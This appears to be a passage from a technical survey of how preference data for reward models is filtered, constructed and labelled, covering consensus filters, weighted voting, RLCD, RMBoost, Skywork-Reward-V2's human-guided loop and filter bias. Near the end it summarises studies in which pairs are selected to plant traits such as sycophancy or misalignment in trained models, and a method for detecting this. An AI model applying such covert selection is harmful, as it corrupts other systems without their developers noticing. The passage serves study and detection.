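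Requiring two filters to agree did little to improve a new preference model in the WorldPM project. Wang and colleagues filtered 2 million StackExchange pairs with two released reward models, Athene-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining pairs. It averaged 73.4 over five test scores with Athene as the filter, 73.6 with Qwen, and 73.6 when both had to agree. All three results were well below the two filters' average of 77.

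Stricter consensus filters have worked for training language models. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DMAPO, a method that kept 1,871 of 54,236 answers from the language model Mistral 7B. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored each answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth looked for flaws in the reasoning and could subtract up to 0.15 points. An answer counted as good if all three scores were at least 7, and bad if all three were at most 4. The method also discarded answers whose three scores varied too much.

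Yao and colleagues then trained Mistral on these answers without a reward model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10, it reached 7.50. Training on the same number of randomly chosen answers gave 7.10, and choosing by helpfulness alone gave 7.18. But Mistral had scored 7.41 before this training, so most of DMAPO's advantage on this test comes from not lowering the score as the other selections did. GPT-4o, which had no part in the filtering, preferred DMAPO's answers to those of several rival methods by wider margins. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not improve on MT-Bench.

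Because the same model is used for all three evaluators, their agreement mainly shows that an answer meets three criteria, and is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. An answer is also rejected if it fails any one criterion. Mistral's mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, and Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness evaluator may have penalised long derivations.

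Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, combined judges from different companies in a method called RaRE, which also trains a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the only judge, the language model scored 0.296 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone it scored 0.338. Averaging the two judges gave 0.307. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which they differed most raised the score to 0.347. The best version paired DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to the more confident judge on each answer and ignored answers on which the two strongly disagreed. It scored 0.364, against 0.339 for the best single judge.

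These gains may be partly luck. In a smaller test with the first pair of judges, the score was 0.314 when training used every answer, 0.273 when it ignored 2% of them, 0.330 at 5% and 0.251 at 14%. There is no obvious reason why ignoring 2% would lower the score and ignoring 5% would raise it, unless training runs vary a good deal. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that biases common to both judges remain. Their rule may also drop an answer because one judge detected a safety problem that the other missed.

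Agreement among models is more informative on mathematics problems, where wrong answers seldom match, than on preference pairs, which allow only two verdicts. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter language model for matching the answers that other models agreed on for a set of mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on a different set rose by 8.5 points, compared with 10.5 points when the rewards came from the true answers.

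### Weighting instead of discarding

A filter that is often wrong can still help if the developer does not treat its results as final. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, the study of a weak checking tool mentioned earlier, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer each mathematics problem 64 times. A second model translated each solution into Python code and ran it, and the solution counted as verified if the result matched its answer. The answers were then put to a vote in which each verified answer got ω votes and any other answer got one, and answers that matched the winner were rewarded. Setting ω to 1 gives a plain majority vote, while a very large ω amounts to a hard filter that counts only verified answers.

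Only 25% to 39% of the verified answers were correct, but few answers were correct in the first place. For one of the three language models, 39.4% of verified answers were correct, the tool verified 51.5% of the correct answers, and it classified 73.2% of all answers correctly. These figures imply that about 21% of all answers were correct, and that the tool verified about 21% of the wrong ones. In the formula for kept labels, a is therefore about 2.4 times b, so verification is evidence that an answer is correct. The accuracy of 73.2% is a poor measure of the tool's usefulness here, since a tool that rejected everything would have been right 79% of the time.

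The tool also failed to verify nearly half of the correct answers, which causes trouble for a hard filter. The table gives two invented problems.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the right result | 20, of which 10 verified | 30, none verified |
| Answers with the leading wrong result | 24, of which 5 verified | 4, of which 2 verified |
| Plain majority | 20 to 24, wrong | 30 to 4, right |
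| ω = 5 | 60 to 44, right | 30 to 12, right |
| Verified answers only | 10 to 5, right | 0 to 2, wrong |

On problem A, the extra votes overturn a narrow wrong majority. On problem B, the second model fails to turn the correct solutions into working code, so under the hard filter two mistaken approvals outweigh 30 correct answers. Only the weighted vote gets both problems right. Liao and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a hard filter keeps answers the tool wrongly approved and discards correct answers the tool failed to verify.

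With ω = 5, one model scored 20.8% on AIME 2024 competition problems, up from 15.8% under plain majority voting. A weight of 2 did almost as well, and only hard filtering made the results worse. When the second model checked solutions without running code, the score was 18.3%, so about half of the gain came from running the code. The second model could solve only 1.7% of the problems itself, so it was hardly supplying better answers.

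A developer can treat preference pairs in the same spirit. Let q be the estimated probability that a pair's label is right, and d the score gap r(chosen) − r(rejected). The loss then becomes

loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, where d is the gap between the two answers' scores. A pair with q = 0.9 pushes the gap towards 2.2, and one with q = 0.6 pushes it towards 0.4. A pair with q = 0.5 pulls the two scores together, whereas leaving the pair out would have no effect on them. A doubtful label therefore has less influence, but the reward model still trains on both answers.

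Estimating q well requires some gold labels. Using such labels, Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, found that combining all the judges' verdicts into one calibrated probability worked better than keeping only the most accurate judges across four sets of answer pairs. Even a judge that is wrong more often than right can help if its bias is consistent, because calibration can count its approval as evidence against an answer. Li measured the quality of the probabilities, so the benefit to a reward model trained on them has not yet been shown.

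Discarding pairs does little harm when the filter removes few of them. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a judge scored answers against a checklist of requirements, and the filter first removed the pairs with the smallest score differences. When it removed 20% or 40% of pairs, the method of choosing them made little difference. When it removed 90%, the language model trained on the rest was much worse, apparently because training requires some of the harder pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead uses a ready-made preference-tuned model to select the most difficult 10% of pairs for training a new reward model. This is risky if the labels are noisy, since close pairs are the easiest to mislabel.

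Weighting is not always enough either. In the RaRE experiments, giving more weight to the more confident judge scored 0.330 on its own, slightly below either judge alone, and it helped only after the strongest disagreements were removed. This is compatible with Liao and colleagues' result, because their hard filter discarded about half of the correct answers, while RaRE's best setting on medical questions ignored only a small share of the data, where the judges' scores were least reliable.

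## Constructed pairs and human labels as other ways out

Reward models, judges and checking programs assess answers after a language model has written them. A developer can skip that assessment by constructing pairs, which means controlling how the model writes the answers so that the label is fixed in advance. ALMoST's rule of preferring answers from larger models with better prompts was an early version of this. A developer can also pay people to label a small part of the data and use their labels to guide the machines that label the rest.

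### Choosing the label first

*RLCD* (2023), short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, gives one language model two versions of each prompt, one that encourages a quality such as helpfulness and one that discourages it. For the sky question, the first might ask for a precise explanation and the second for a vague one. The answer to the encouraging version counts as chosen, and nothing scores the answers afterwards.

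The label comes from the developer, who knows which version of the instruction asks for the better answer. The model only has to follow the instruction, so it does not need to be good at ranking finished answers. The label can still be wrong. Suppose the quality of answers to each version follows a bell curve, with the same spread but a different average. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, the label is right 76% of the time, and if they are two apart, 92% of the time. More extreme instructions make the labels more reliable, but they also produce answers that look less like those the reward model will later score.

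In *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the model first writes an ordinary answer. The method then picks a label, "more preferred" or "less preferred", and the model writes a second answer to fit it, guided by a list of aspects such as relevance and completeness. The model can see the first answer while writing the second, so it matters less if the first happens to be unusually good or bad.

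Shen and colleagues compared four ways of making synthetic pairs with PaLM 2-L, a Google language model. The table gives the accuracy of one small reward model, Gemini-Nano-1, on held-out pairs from three datasets.

| Training data | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| Plus pairs labelled by a judge | 61.3% | 76.2% | 73.8% |
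| Plus West-of-N pairs | 60.9% | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| Plus RLCD pairs | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| Plus RMBoost pairs | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |

Adding constructed pairs raised accuracy on all three datasets, while adding judge-labelled pairs lowered it. Without the original data, constructed pairs from RLCD gave 60.2% accuracy on question answering, compared with 59.4% for West-of-N and 56.3% for judge-labelled pairs. RLCD beat both in all 12 combinations of reward model and dataset.

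The margins are often small. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each comes from 256 test pairs. A difference of one percentage point would then be only two or three pairs. The consistent order across reward models is better evidence than any single score.

Constructed pairs have fewer wrong labels, but their answers are less typical. To measure this cost, Shen and colleagues treat training on constructed pairs as training on ordinary pairs, some of which count more than others. For RMBoost, the weight of a pair is

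β = P(second answer | prompt, first answer, label, instruction) / P(second answer | prompt)

A weight of 1 means that the model was just as likely to write the second answer without the instruction as with it. RLCD steers both answers, so its weight contains two such ratios and can be further from 1. The measured median weight was closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD.

The derivation leaves out the chance that the construction produces a wrong label. The full formula also divides by the probability that people would agree with the label, which is close to zero for a mislabelled pair and would make its weight enormous. Shen and colleagues cancel this term, arguing that a developer can add a copy of every pair with the answers swapped. Swapping ensures that the first answer wins half the time, but it doesn't correct wrong labels.

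RMBoost can also have a judge check the finished pairs and drop the doubtful ones. Removing this filter lowered the score by 0.6 points on question answering and 1.2 on UltraFeedback, and made no difference on summaries. Removing the list of aspects lowered the score more on every dataset, including by 4.3 points on question answering. The developer's description of a good answer was therefore more useful than the judge's check. But a quality that the developer forgets to list will probably not influence the pairs.

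### Answering a different question

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get a worse answer without asking for bad writing. A language model answers a user's question normally, writes a related question with a different meaning, and then answers the new question well. The second answer may be accurate and fluent, but it is used as the rejected answer because it doesn't address the original question. For the sky question, it might be a careful explanation of why sunsets are red.

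These pairs are the training data for a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In each round, the current judge assesses every pair 15 times, and one assessment that reaches the known label goes into the training set. If none does, the pair is left out. The next judge starts again from the original language model, Llama 3 70B, and trains on the selected assessments.

This procedure resembles an agreement filter run by the target, but it discards far fewer of the pairs that the target finds difficult. A judge that reaches the right verdict on a pair only 20% of the time has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 15 attempts. Even at 5% per attempt, the chance is 54%. A majority vote would almost always get the first pair wrong, so an agreement filter based on that vote would drop it. But a judge can also reach the right verdict by luck, and its faulty reasoning then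 enters the training set. If the constructed label is wrong, the method selects an argument for the worse answer.

Over five rounds, the judge's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4 to 88.3. Training the same model on about 10,000 pairs with human ratings gave 85.6 after one round and 87.0 after four. Other tests showed smaller gains. Agreement with people on MT-Bench conversations rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and accuracy on pairs from HelpSteer2, a human-rated dataset, rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

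The largest gain on RewardBench was in Chat Hard, where the score rose from 58.9 to 84.2. Many of the wrong answers in that category respond to a similar but different instruction, as they do in the training pairs, so the training data closely resembles the test. The judge may have become much better at noticing when an answer misses the question, but only slightly better at comparing two answers that both address it.

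Asking the language model directly for a bad answer also worked, but less well, with a RewardBench score of 80.7 compared with 83.8 for altering the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model already reasonably aligned with human preferences. Much of the information about what people want therefore came from that model's earlier training.

### Pairs from raw web text

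Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, build comparisons from existing web text rather than text a language model generated for the purpose. They cut passages from mathematical web pages in two and train a reward model to score each passage's true continuation above the continuations of the other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. The labels are certain in that only one continuation followed each opening, but nobody has checked that it is the best one.

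Training on 11 million tokens, or word fragments, raised accuracy by up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and by up to 16.1 points on its mathematics questions. These figures are peaks during training, so they slightly overstate the gains. The gains depended heavily on how difficult the comparisons were. When Fan and colleagues cut the text only at the ends of sentences, the average gain was just 0.8 points. They explain that this rule made them discard many passages, so the remaining ones came from unrelated pages and their continuations were easy to reject. Cutting anywhere left several consecutive pieces of the same page in a batch, and the model had to use finer details of the text to tell them apart.

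The reward models were still weak in absolute terms. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 36.2 on RewardBench 2, while the Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size and family scored 74.7. In reinforcement learning, a larger web-trained reward model raised a language model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 26.8% to 42.0%, but most of that gain did not come from the web text, since the same reward model before any web training raised accuracy to 39.9%.

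Web text looks more useful as preparation for ordinary preference data. Fan and colleagues then trained the 3-billion-parameter model on a standard mixture of preference pairs. It gained 10.4 points if it had first trained on web text and 6.5 if it had not. It gained 13.1 points when it started from a version already trained to follow instructions.

### Traces of the construction

A reward model can learn the wrong thing from a constructed pair even when the label is right. *DT2IT-MRM*, the project on reward models for images and text, avoids pairs made by inserting errors because reward models trained on them generalise poorly. These models learn the patterns that distinguish an edited answer from the original and miss what makes one answer better. For example, a language model that worsens the scattering explanation might always add a vague phrase at the end. The reward model can then rank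 every such pair correctly by detecting the phrase, without learning anything about light.

RMBoost can have this problem because its second answer is a rewritten version of the first. The reward models trained on its pairs also did well on ordinary pairs, so they had learned more than editing traces. But chosen answers from both RMBoost and RLCD tended to be longer than rejected ones, so a reward model could learn to prefer longer answers. The altered question in *Self-Taught Evaluators* leaves fewer traces, because both answers are real attempts to answer some question and the reader needs the prompt to tell which is right. A developer can check for traces by training a small model on the answers without the prompts. If it can still identify most of the chosen answers, the construction has probably left a pattern.

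When all of a model's answers to a question about an image are good, *DT2IT-MRM* adds noise to the image and asks the same model again to get a worse one. The new answer is likely to contain mistakes, but they aren't deliberate, and the answer is still in the model's usual style. GPT-5.2 then labels the candidates by comparing them with a reference answer and scoring them twice, once side by side and once separately. Only pairs ranked in the same order both times are kept. This filter cut the data from 405,000 pairs to 337,000 and raised overall accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%. Because the same model did both scorings, the filter mainly removed errors caused by the order of the answers or by which other answers were shown with them.

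### Gold and silver labels

Constructed pairs work best when a developer can describe the difference between a good and a bad answer in advance. For preferences that are hard to describe, a person has to look at the answers. Skywork-Reward-V2 shows how much developers can do with a limited number of human labels. Liu and colleagues took their 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of them contain prompts or answers written by machines.

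The work had two stages. The first used fewer than a million pairs, with gold labels from people and silver labels from language model judges that had seen similar gold-labelled pairs. The silver set was used mainly to train the reward model, and the gold set to test it and guide the judges.

Language models first described each pair, giving the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference was, what a user would want from the answer, and a short guideline for comparing the two answers. Annotators corrected these descriptions before labelling the pair. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They could also consult other language models, but had to choose the label themselves.

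Fewer than 20 people did this work over about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or around 100,000 gold labels in total. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, less than the $1 minimum that Lambert gives for a human comparison.

The first stage ran for eight rounds, each with three steps.

1. **Train and test.** A reward model learns from the silver pairs. Liu and colleagues keep the version that ranks the most gold pairs correctly, which they call the best reward model.
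2. **Find similar pairs.** For each gold pair, they note the probability p that the best reward model gives to the human label. They then retrieve k similar pairs from the unchecked pool, using the rule below.
3. **Label.** For each retrieved pair, they look up similar gold pairs and put up to eight of them into the judges' prompt as examples. Several language models each judge the pair repeatedly, and a vote within and then across models decides the silver label.

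The number of pairs to retrieve is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the model gives the human label a probability of 0.7, then 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, so k is 3. At 0.95, k is 1. The rule has a sharp step in the middle, since a model that barely gets a pair right, with p = 0.51, triggers only four retrievals and one that barely gets it wrong triggers eight.

Suppose the reward model has learned to score a chatty tone highly and gives the human label on the sky pair a probability of 0.31. The method fetches eight pairs with similar questions, and the judges can see the sky pair and its human label as an example when they assess the eight. The next reward model then trains on eight more pairs of the kind the previous model got wrong.

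An agreement filter run by the target model would have discarded the sky pair. Here a person has already decided which response is better, so the developer knows that the disagreement is the model's mistake and can spend the labelling budget on correcting it.

### Why the loop stays open

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and used no new human labels. It applied the agreement checks described earlier, which rely on the best reward model, the judges and a separate gold reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. The judges again received gold examples.

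Reward models do most of the filtering at this stage, and one of them is an earlier version of the target. The gold model keeps the process from being fully circular because its training labels do not come from the best model or the judges. If the best model starts to favor chatty answers, that bias may enter the next training set, but it cannot affect the gold model. When the gold model and the best model disagree, the gold model's verdict can still contain information from people that the target has not learned. In the notation used earlier, I(X;S|Z_t) stays above zero, where S is the gold model's verdicts.

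The gold labels are not fully independent of language models, because the annotators used language models to check facts and followed guidelines that language models had drafted. An error shared by those models and the judges could therefore enter the gold labels. The gold model also stops changing when the human labelling stops, so there is a fixed amount to learn from it.

Liu and colleagues tested the filters by having people judge random samples of the pairs that each filter would keep or flip. Flipping a pair swaps its chosen and rejected answers. The table shows how often people agreed with each decision.

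| Filter | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B (2024) | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward 27B (2024) | 72% | 61% |
| Both 2024 models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

The two older models were trained on the same 80,000 pairs, and combining them worked no better than using the larger one alone. Combining the best model with the gold model worked better than using either alone. Both results would be expected if the older models share most of their errors and the gold model makes different ones. The gold model alone also outperformed the best model, even though it was trained on far fewer pairs.

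Liu and colleagues do not say how many pairs this test used or who judged them. If the judges followed the same guidelines as the annotators who made the gold labels, the test would favour the gold model and would partly measure how well that model reproduces the project's own standards.

The figures also give a rough estimate of how noisy the public data was. The final selection kept 26 million pairs and set aside 14 million. If people would agree with 86% of the labels on the kept pairs and 8% of the original labels on the rest, then about 59% of all the original labels were right, and the filtering kept 95% of the right labels and 22% of the wrong ones. The real pipeline combined several rules, so these numbers only indicate the scale.

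### What the human labels contributed

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the method in the first round only, because running all eight rounds for every variant would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Giving the judges similar gold pairs as examples added 0.9 points over judging without them, so a human label can improve the labels of pairs that no person has seen.

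How the people worked mattered as much as the fact that they were people. In a separate test, the starting model scored 71.0.

| Information available to the annotators | Score |
|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Plus descriptions written by language models | 72.1 |
| Plus search, language models and the full guidelines | 74.2 |

Each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. The gain of 0.4 from unaided annotators may therefore not be real, but the gain of 3.2 with the full protocol is much larger than that difference. A developer who spends money on replacing a judge with hurried annotators who can't check facts may see little improvement.

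A comparison with the gold labels supports the same conclusion. On objective questions, judges working alone matched 75% of the gold labels, people without tools matched 81%, and judges guided by people and retrieved examples matched 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. People with tools produced the gold labels, so the comparison measures how closely each method reproduces the full protocol, not whether the protocol is right.

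The most direct test of the loop ran all eight rounds without human guidance. It accepted the pairs that the best reward model agreed with and used judges without gold examples to decide the rest. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Round | No curation | Best model and judges only | With human guidance | With human guidance and flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
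| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Eight automatic rounds achieved about as much as one human-guided round. The automatic version improved by 3.2 points, probably because the judges added some information of their own. But its score had already levelled off, at 74.8 in round 7 and 74.2 in round 8, while the human-guided version was still improving.

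More data did not make up for a lack of curation, as the earlier result with 12 million uncurated pairs showed. In another test, a reward model trained on all the popular public preference datasets together scored 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of a model trained on the best single dataset. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of an early version of the collection, outperformed the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

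The annotators who made the gold labels prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they could not decide. They followed a guideline for each pair instead of their own taste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. The method is therefore best supported for questions on which careful people mostly agree, and it may be less reliable for tone or style.

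### Flipping discarded pairs

A pair with the wrong label becomes useful if the developer swaps its answers. Liu and colleagues tried this with the pairs their pipeline had rejected. The main 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the 26 million kept pairs, averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. Adding swapped pairs from the other 14 million raised the average to 88.6. The largest gains were in telling substance from style and in recognising correct answers.

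Yeh and Li had found the reverse, that flipping suspect labels gave worse results than removing them. The accuracy of the filters may explain the difference. Yeh and Li used released reward models, and in the test above, people agreed with only 57% to 61% of the flips made by Skywork's older models. If 60% of flips are right, flipping adds two wrong labels for every three right ones. With the best and gold models combined, 92% of the flips were right.

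The rounds without human guidance fit this explanation, because adding flipped pairs in those rounds made almost no difference, with a score of 74.5 compared with 74.2 in the final round. Agreement between a reward model and judges was apparently enough reason to keep a pair but not to flip it. Flipping is therefore worth trying only after people have checked a sample of the flipped pairs. Liu and colleagues did not examine the whole flipped pool in detail, and they warn that it may contain noisy labels whose effects their benchmarks do not show.

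### Rounds without new human labels

*DT2IT-MRM* also alternates between filtering and retraining, but people add no labels during these rounds. Its first reward model is trained on 470,000 pairs. About 337,000 are the pairs that GPT-5.2 scored using reference answers, and the other 133,000 come from people's choices between generated images.

Each public dataset then goes through three steps. First, several reward models score every pair, and their votes give an estimate of how strongly the chosen answer is preferred. Among the pairs where the estimate favours the rejected answer, the method flips the labels of the half with the most negative values. Second, the method keeps the labels that match the preference of the project's own reward model. Third, several vision-language models compare the answers in each remaining pair in both orders, and the majority vote sets the label. The method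 discards only ties. After retraining, the second and third steps run again on the whole training set.

| Training data | Pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pairs | 470,000 | 79.4% |
| Initial pairs plus uncurated public pairs | 942,000 | 75.5% |
| After round 1 | 869,000 | 80.0% |
| After round 2 | 929,000 | 80.5% |

Adding the public data without curation lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and curating it more than reversed the drop. The curated set is only 13,000 pairs smaller than the uncurated one, so most of the improvement must have come from changing labels. Discarding every pair that the reward model disagreed with would have been a very different method, and these results are little evidence of how well it would have worked.

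Compared with the initial pairs alone, however, two rounds and nearly half a million more pairs added 1.1 points. On the largest of the three benchmarks, accuracy was 79.3% both before and after. The gain came from the other two, one of which has only 170 pairs. The uncurated data gave the best result on that benchmark, 92.9%, perhaps because it included training pairs from the same project.

The gains per round in *DT2IT-MRM* and Skywork-Reward-V2 are not directly comparable, because *DT2IT-MRM* started from good data, which leaves less room for improvement, and used different benchmarks. But its gains were modest, like those from judges and the model's own rankings in the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 without human guidance. In *DT2IT-MRM*, the reference answers and human image choices were in place before the first round, and the later rounds depended on what other models could add.

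## What a borrowed filter passes on and what it throws away

A borrowed filter adds information that the labels lack, but it also has biases. It removes pairs that conflict with those biases even when their labels are right, so the target reward model ends up more like the filter than it would if it were trained on the original data.

### Moving towards the checker's estimate

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, work out where this leads in a simple case. A model has to learn an unknown set of numbers, θ\*, that relates inputs to outputs. It makes a first estimate from a little real data and generates new data from that estimate. A checker with its own estimate, θ_c, accepts a generated point (x, y) if

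|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here xᵀθ_c is the output the checker predicts, and the right-hand side is the maximum distance allowed between a point's output and that prediction. A smaller r makes the checker stricter, while σ_c allows for noise. The model's new estimate is then based on the accepted points, which lie near the checker's predictions, so it moves towards θ_c.

One round of filtering can reduce error when real data is scarce and increase it when real data is plentiful, because the checker reduces random error but adds its own bias. With plenty of generated data, the error in any one direction changes roughly from 1/μ² to b² + m²/μ², where μ² grows with the amount of real data, m is below 1 and measures how much random error remains, and b comes from the checker's bias. This leaves out a term that is small when the bias is small. If m is 0.7 and b is 0.05, the error falls from 0.010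 to 0.0074 when μ² is 100, but triples from 0.001 to 0.003 when μ² is 1,000.

Yi and colleagues prove that, under a suitable retraining procedure and with ever more generated data, the model's estimate converges over many rounds to the checker's estimate, θ_c, and not to the true value, θ\*. Suppose the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 11, the model starts at 6, and each round halves its distance from 11. Its estimates are then 8.5, 9.75, 10.38 and 10.69. The error falls from 4 to 1.5 and 0.25, then rises to 0.38 and 0.69 as it approaches 1. The model still ends up more accurate than it started, but it was most accurate after two rounds. A stricter checker changes the speed of convergence but not the end point.

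Yi and colleagues also tested generative models. One model learned to draw handwritten digits from 500 real images, then trained for 40 rounds on its own output. A checker trained on up to 60,000 real images picked the most realistic 10% of the images of each digit. With the strongest checker, the images improved quickly and then levelled off. The best score, which measures distance from real images, was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker checkers, the images stopped improving early or got worse, and without a checker they got much worse.

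In the other experiment, a small language model summarised news articles for 15 rounds. Each time, it retrained on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones, as measured by ROUGE-1. Its score rose and then levelled off, while a model without the filter stayed near its starting score. But the checker had the human-written summaries, and ROUGE-1 was also the test, so the experiment could not have shown the model drifting away from what people want. Word overlap can be a poor guide to what people want. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study of summaries of Reddit posts, ROUGE matched human labellers' choices in about 57% of comparisons between ordinary models' summaries. For models trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

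None of these experiments trained a reward model, so applying the result to reward models is an inference. It is most plausible when the target labels new pairs itself and the same filter screens them in every round. If a developer filters a fixed set of labels once, only the one-round result applies, and the original labels still influence what the target learns. The theory also assumes one right answer to converge to, which Yi and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of language.

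The natural remedy is to stop after a few rounds, when accuracy on human labels stops rising. This requires human labels that the filter did not select, and it does not remove the bias from earlier rounds.

### How unusual preferences disappear

A borrowed filter is most likely to discard the preferences that set a project apart. Suppose a company wants its assistant to answer customers in one sentence. It has 1,000 preference pairs, all correctly labelled, and in 100 of them a one-sentence answer beats a fuller one. A general-purpose reward model agrees with 80% of the other 900 pairs but only 20% of these 100. A filter that keeps only the pairs the model agrees with leaves 740, of which 20 favour one-sentence answers. The share of pairs with that preference falls from 10% to 2.7%. Label accuracy does not reveal the loss, because it is 100% before and after filtering.

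Noisy labels make the problem worse. Suppose only 70% of the labels in each group are right. The filter then keeps 504 right and 54 wrong labels among the ordinary pairs. Among the company's pairs, it keeps 14 right and 24 wrong labels, because a filter that disagrees with 80% of the right labels agrees with 80% of the wrong ones. The overall share of right labels rises from 70% to 87%, which hides a fall to 37% on the company's pairs. On those pairs, the target would probably learn the opposite of what the company wants.

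The simplest remedy is to exempt the project's own pairs from the filter. In the first example, this leaves 820 pairs, of which 12% express the company's preference. In the second, it also leaves the 30 wrong labels in place, so people should check the exempt pairs. At Lambert's estimate of roughly $1 to $10 per human comparison, checking 100 pairs would cost $100 to $1,000.

Exemption works only if the developer knows which pairs are special. If not, people can review a sample of the rejected pairs. In the first example, the filter rejects 180 ordinary pairs and 80 that reflect the company's preference, or 31% of the total. A sample of 50 would contain about 15 of the company's pairs, enough for a reviewer to notice. But a preference found in one pair in 1,000 would account for about one rejected pair in 250, and a small sample could easily contain none. The reviewers also need to know what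 the developer wants, or they may agree with the filter's rejections.

### Preferences that selection adds

Training on selected pairs can also teach a model a trait that is hard to see in any single pair. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali et al., 2026) introduces a method for doing this deliberately, called logit-linear selection. The method measures how much an instruction to show some trait increases a language model's preference for the chosen answer in each pair, and keeps the pairs with the largest increases for training.

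*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied this to a public dataset, using a 1-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 of its 740,000 pairs. Language models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the targeted trait (sycophancy or misalignment) than models trained on a random subset. The effect occurs even when the trained model is not the one that selected the pairs.

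This is an extreme case because the selection kept only about 3% of the pairs and aimed at a particular trait. An agreement filter usually keeps most of the data, so any accidental effect should be much weaker. The experiments also involved no reward model, since the language models were trained directly on the pairs. Even so, the results suggest that a developer can't rule out an inherited preference by reading the surviving pairs one at a time. The same paper tests SALVE, a detection method that searches for a prompt describing what a model learns from the data. SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the hidden traits, but it may work less well when the preference comes from a reward model and doesn't match any short instruction.

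### Values from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model underneath it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored possible one-word answers to 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For the positive questions, Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". In an earlier analysis of ten such models, the choice of base model explained over a quarter of the variation in how differently they ranked words.

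The base models show the same split before anyone trains them as reward models. To see whether preference data removes it, Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical pairs. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped about a third of the way through training. Overcoming most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then reward models built on a third family, Qwen, differed from both. Two released reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, possibly because their training method preserves more of the base model.

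A borrowed reward model can have preferences that none of its annotators expressed. If the reward model being trained has the same base model, the filter will probably remove some of the pairs that would have corrected the preference they share. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Christian and colleagues tested one-word answers, which are very different from the full answers in ordinary preference pairs, and did not test the models as filters.

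Combining filters with different base models may cancel some of these preferences, but the developer needs to know the direction of each filter's bias. Averaging a Llama-based filter with a Gemma-based one might help, but averaging a Gemma-based filter with a Qwen-based one probably would not, since the Qwen models favoured relationships even more strongly than the Gemma models.

### When the best answer depends on the user

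General-purpose reward models also adapt poorly when different users want different answers. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 set-ups on 1,097 groups of four answers that vary in style, including how formal, technical and concise they are. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt that makes it the best of the four. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop calls for a chattier one.

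The most accurate model on pairs, one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, ranked 70.0% of them correctly. It scores 93.7 on RewardBench. No model picked the best of the four answers more than 49.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When Zhou and Li rephrased each prompt in two ways, the Skywork model gave the same ranking for all three versions only 58% of the time.

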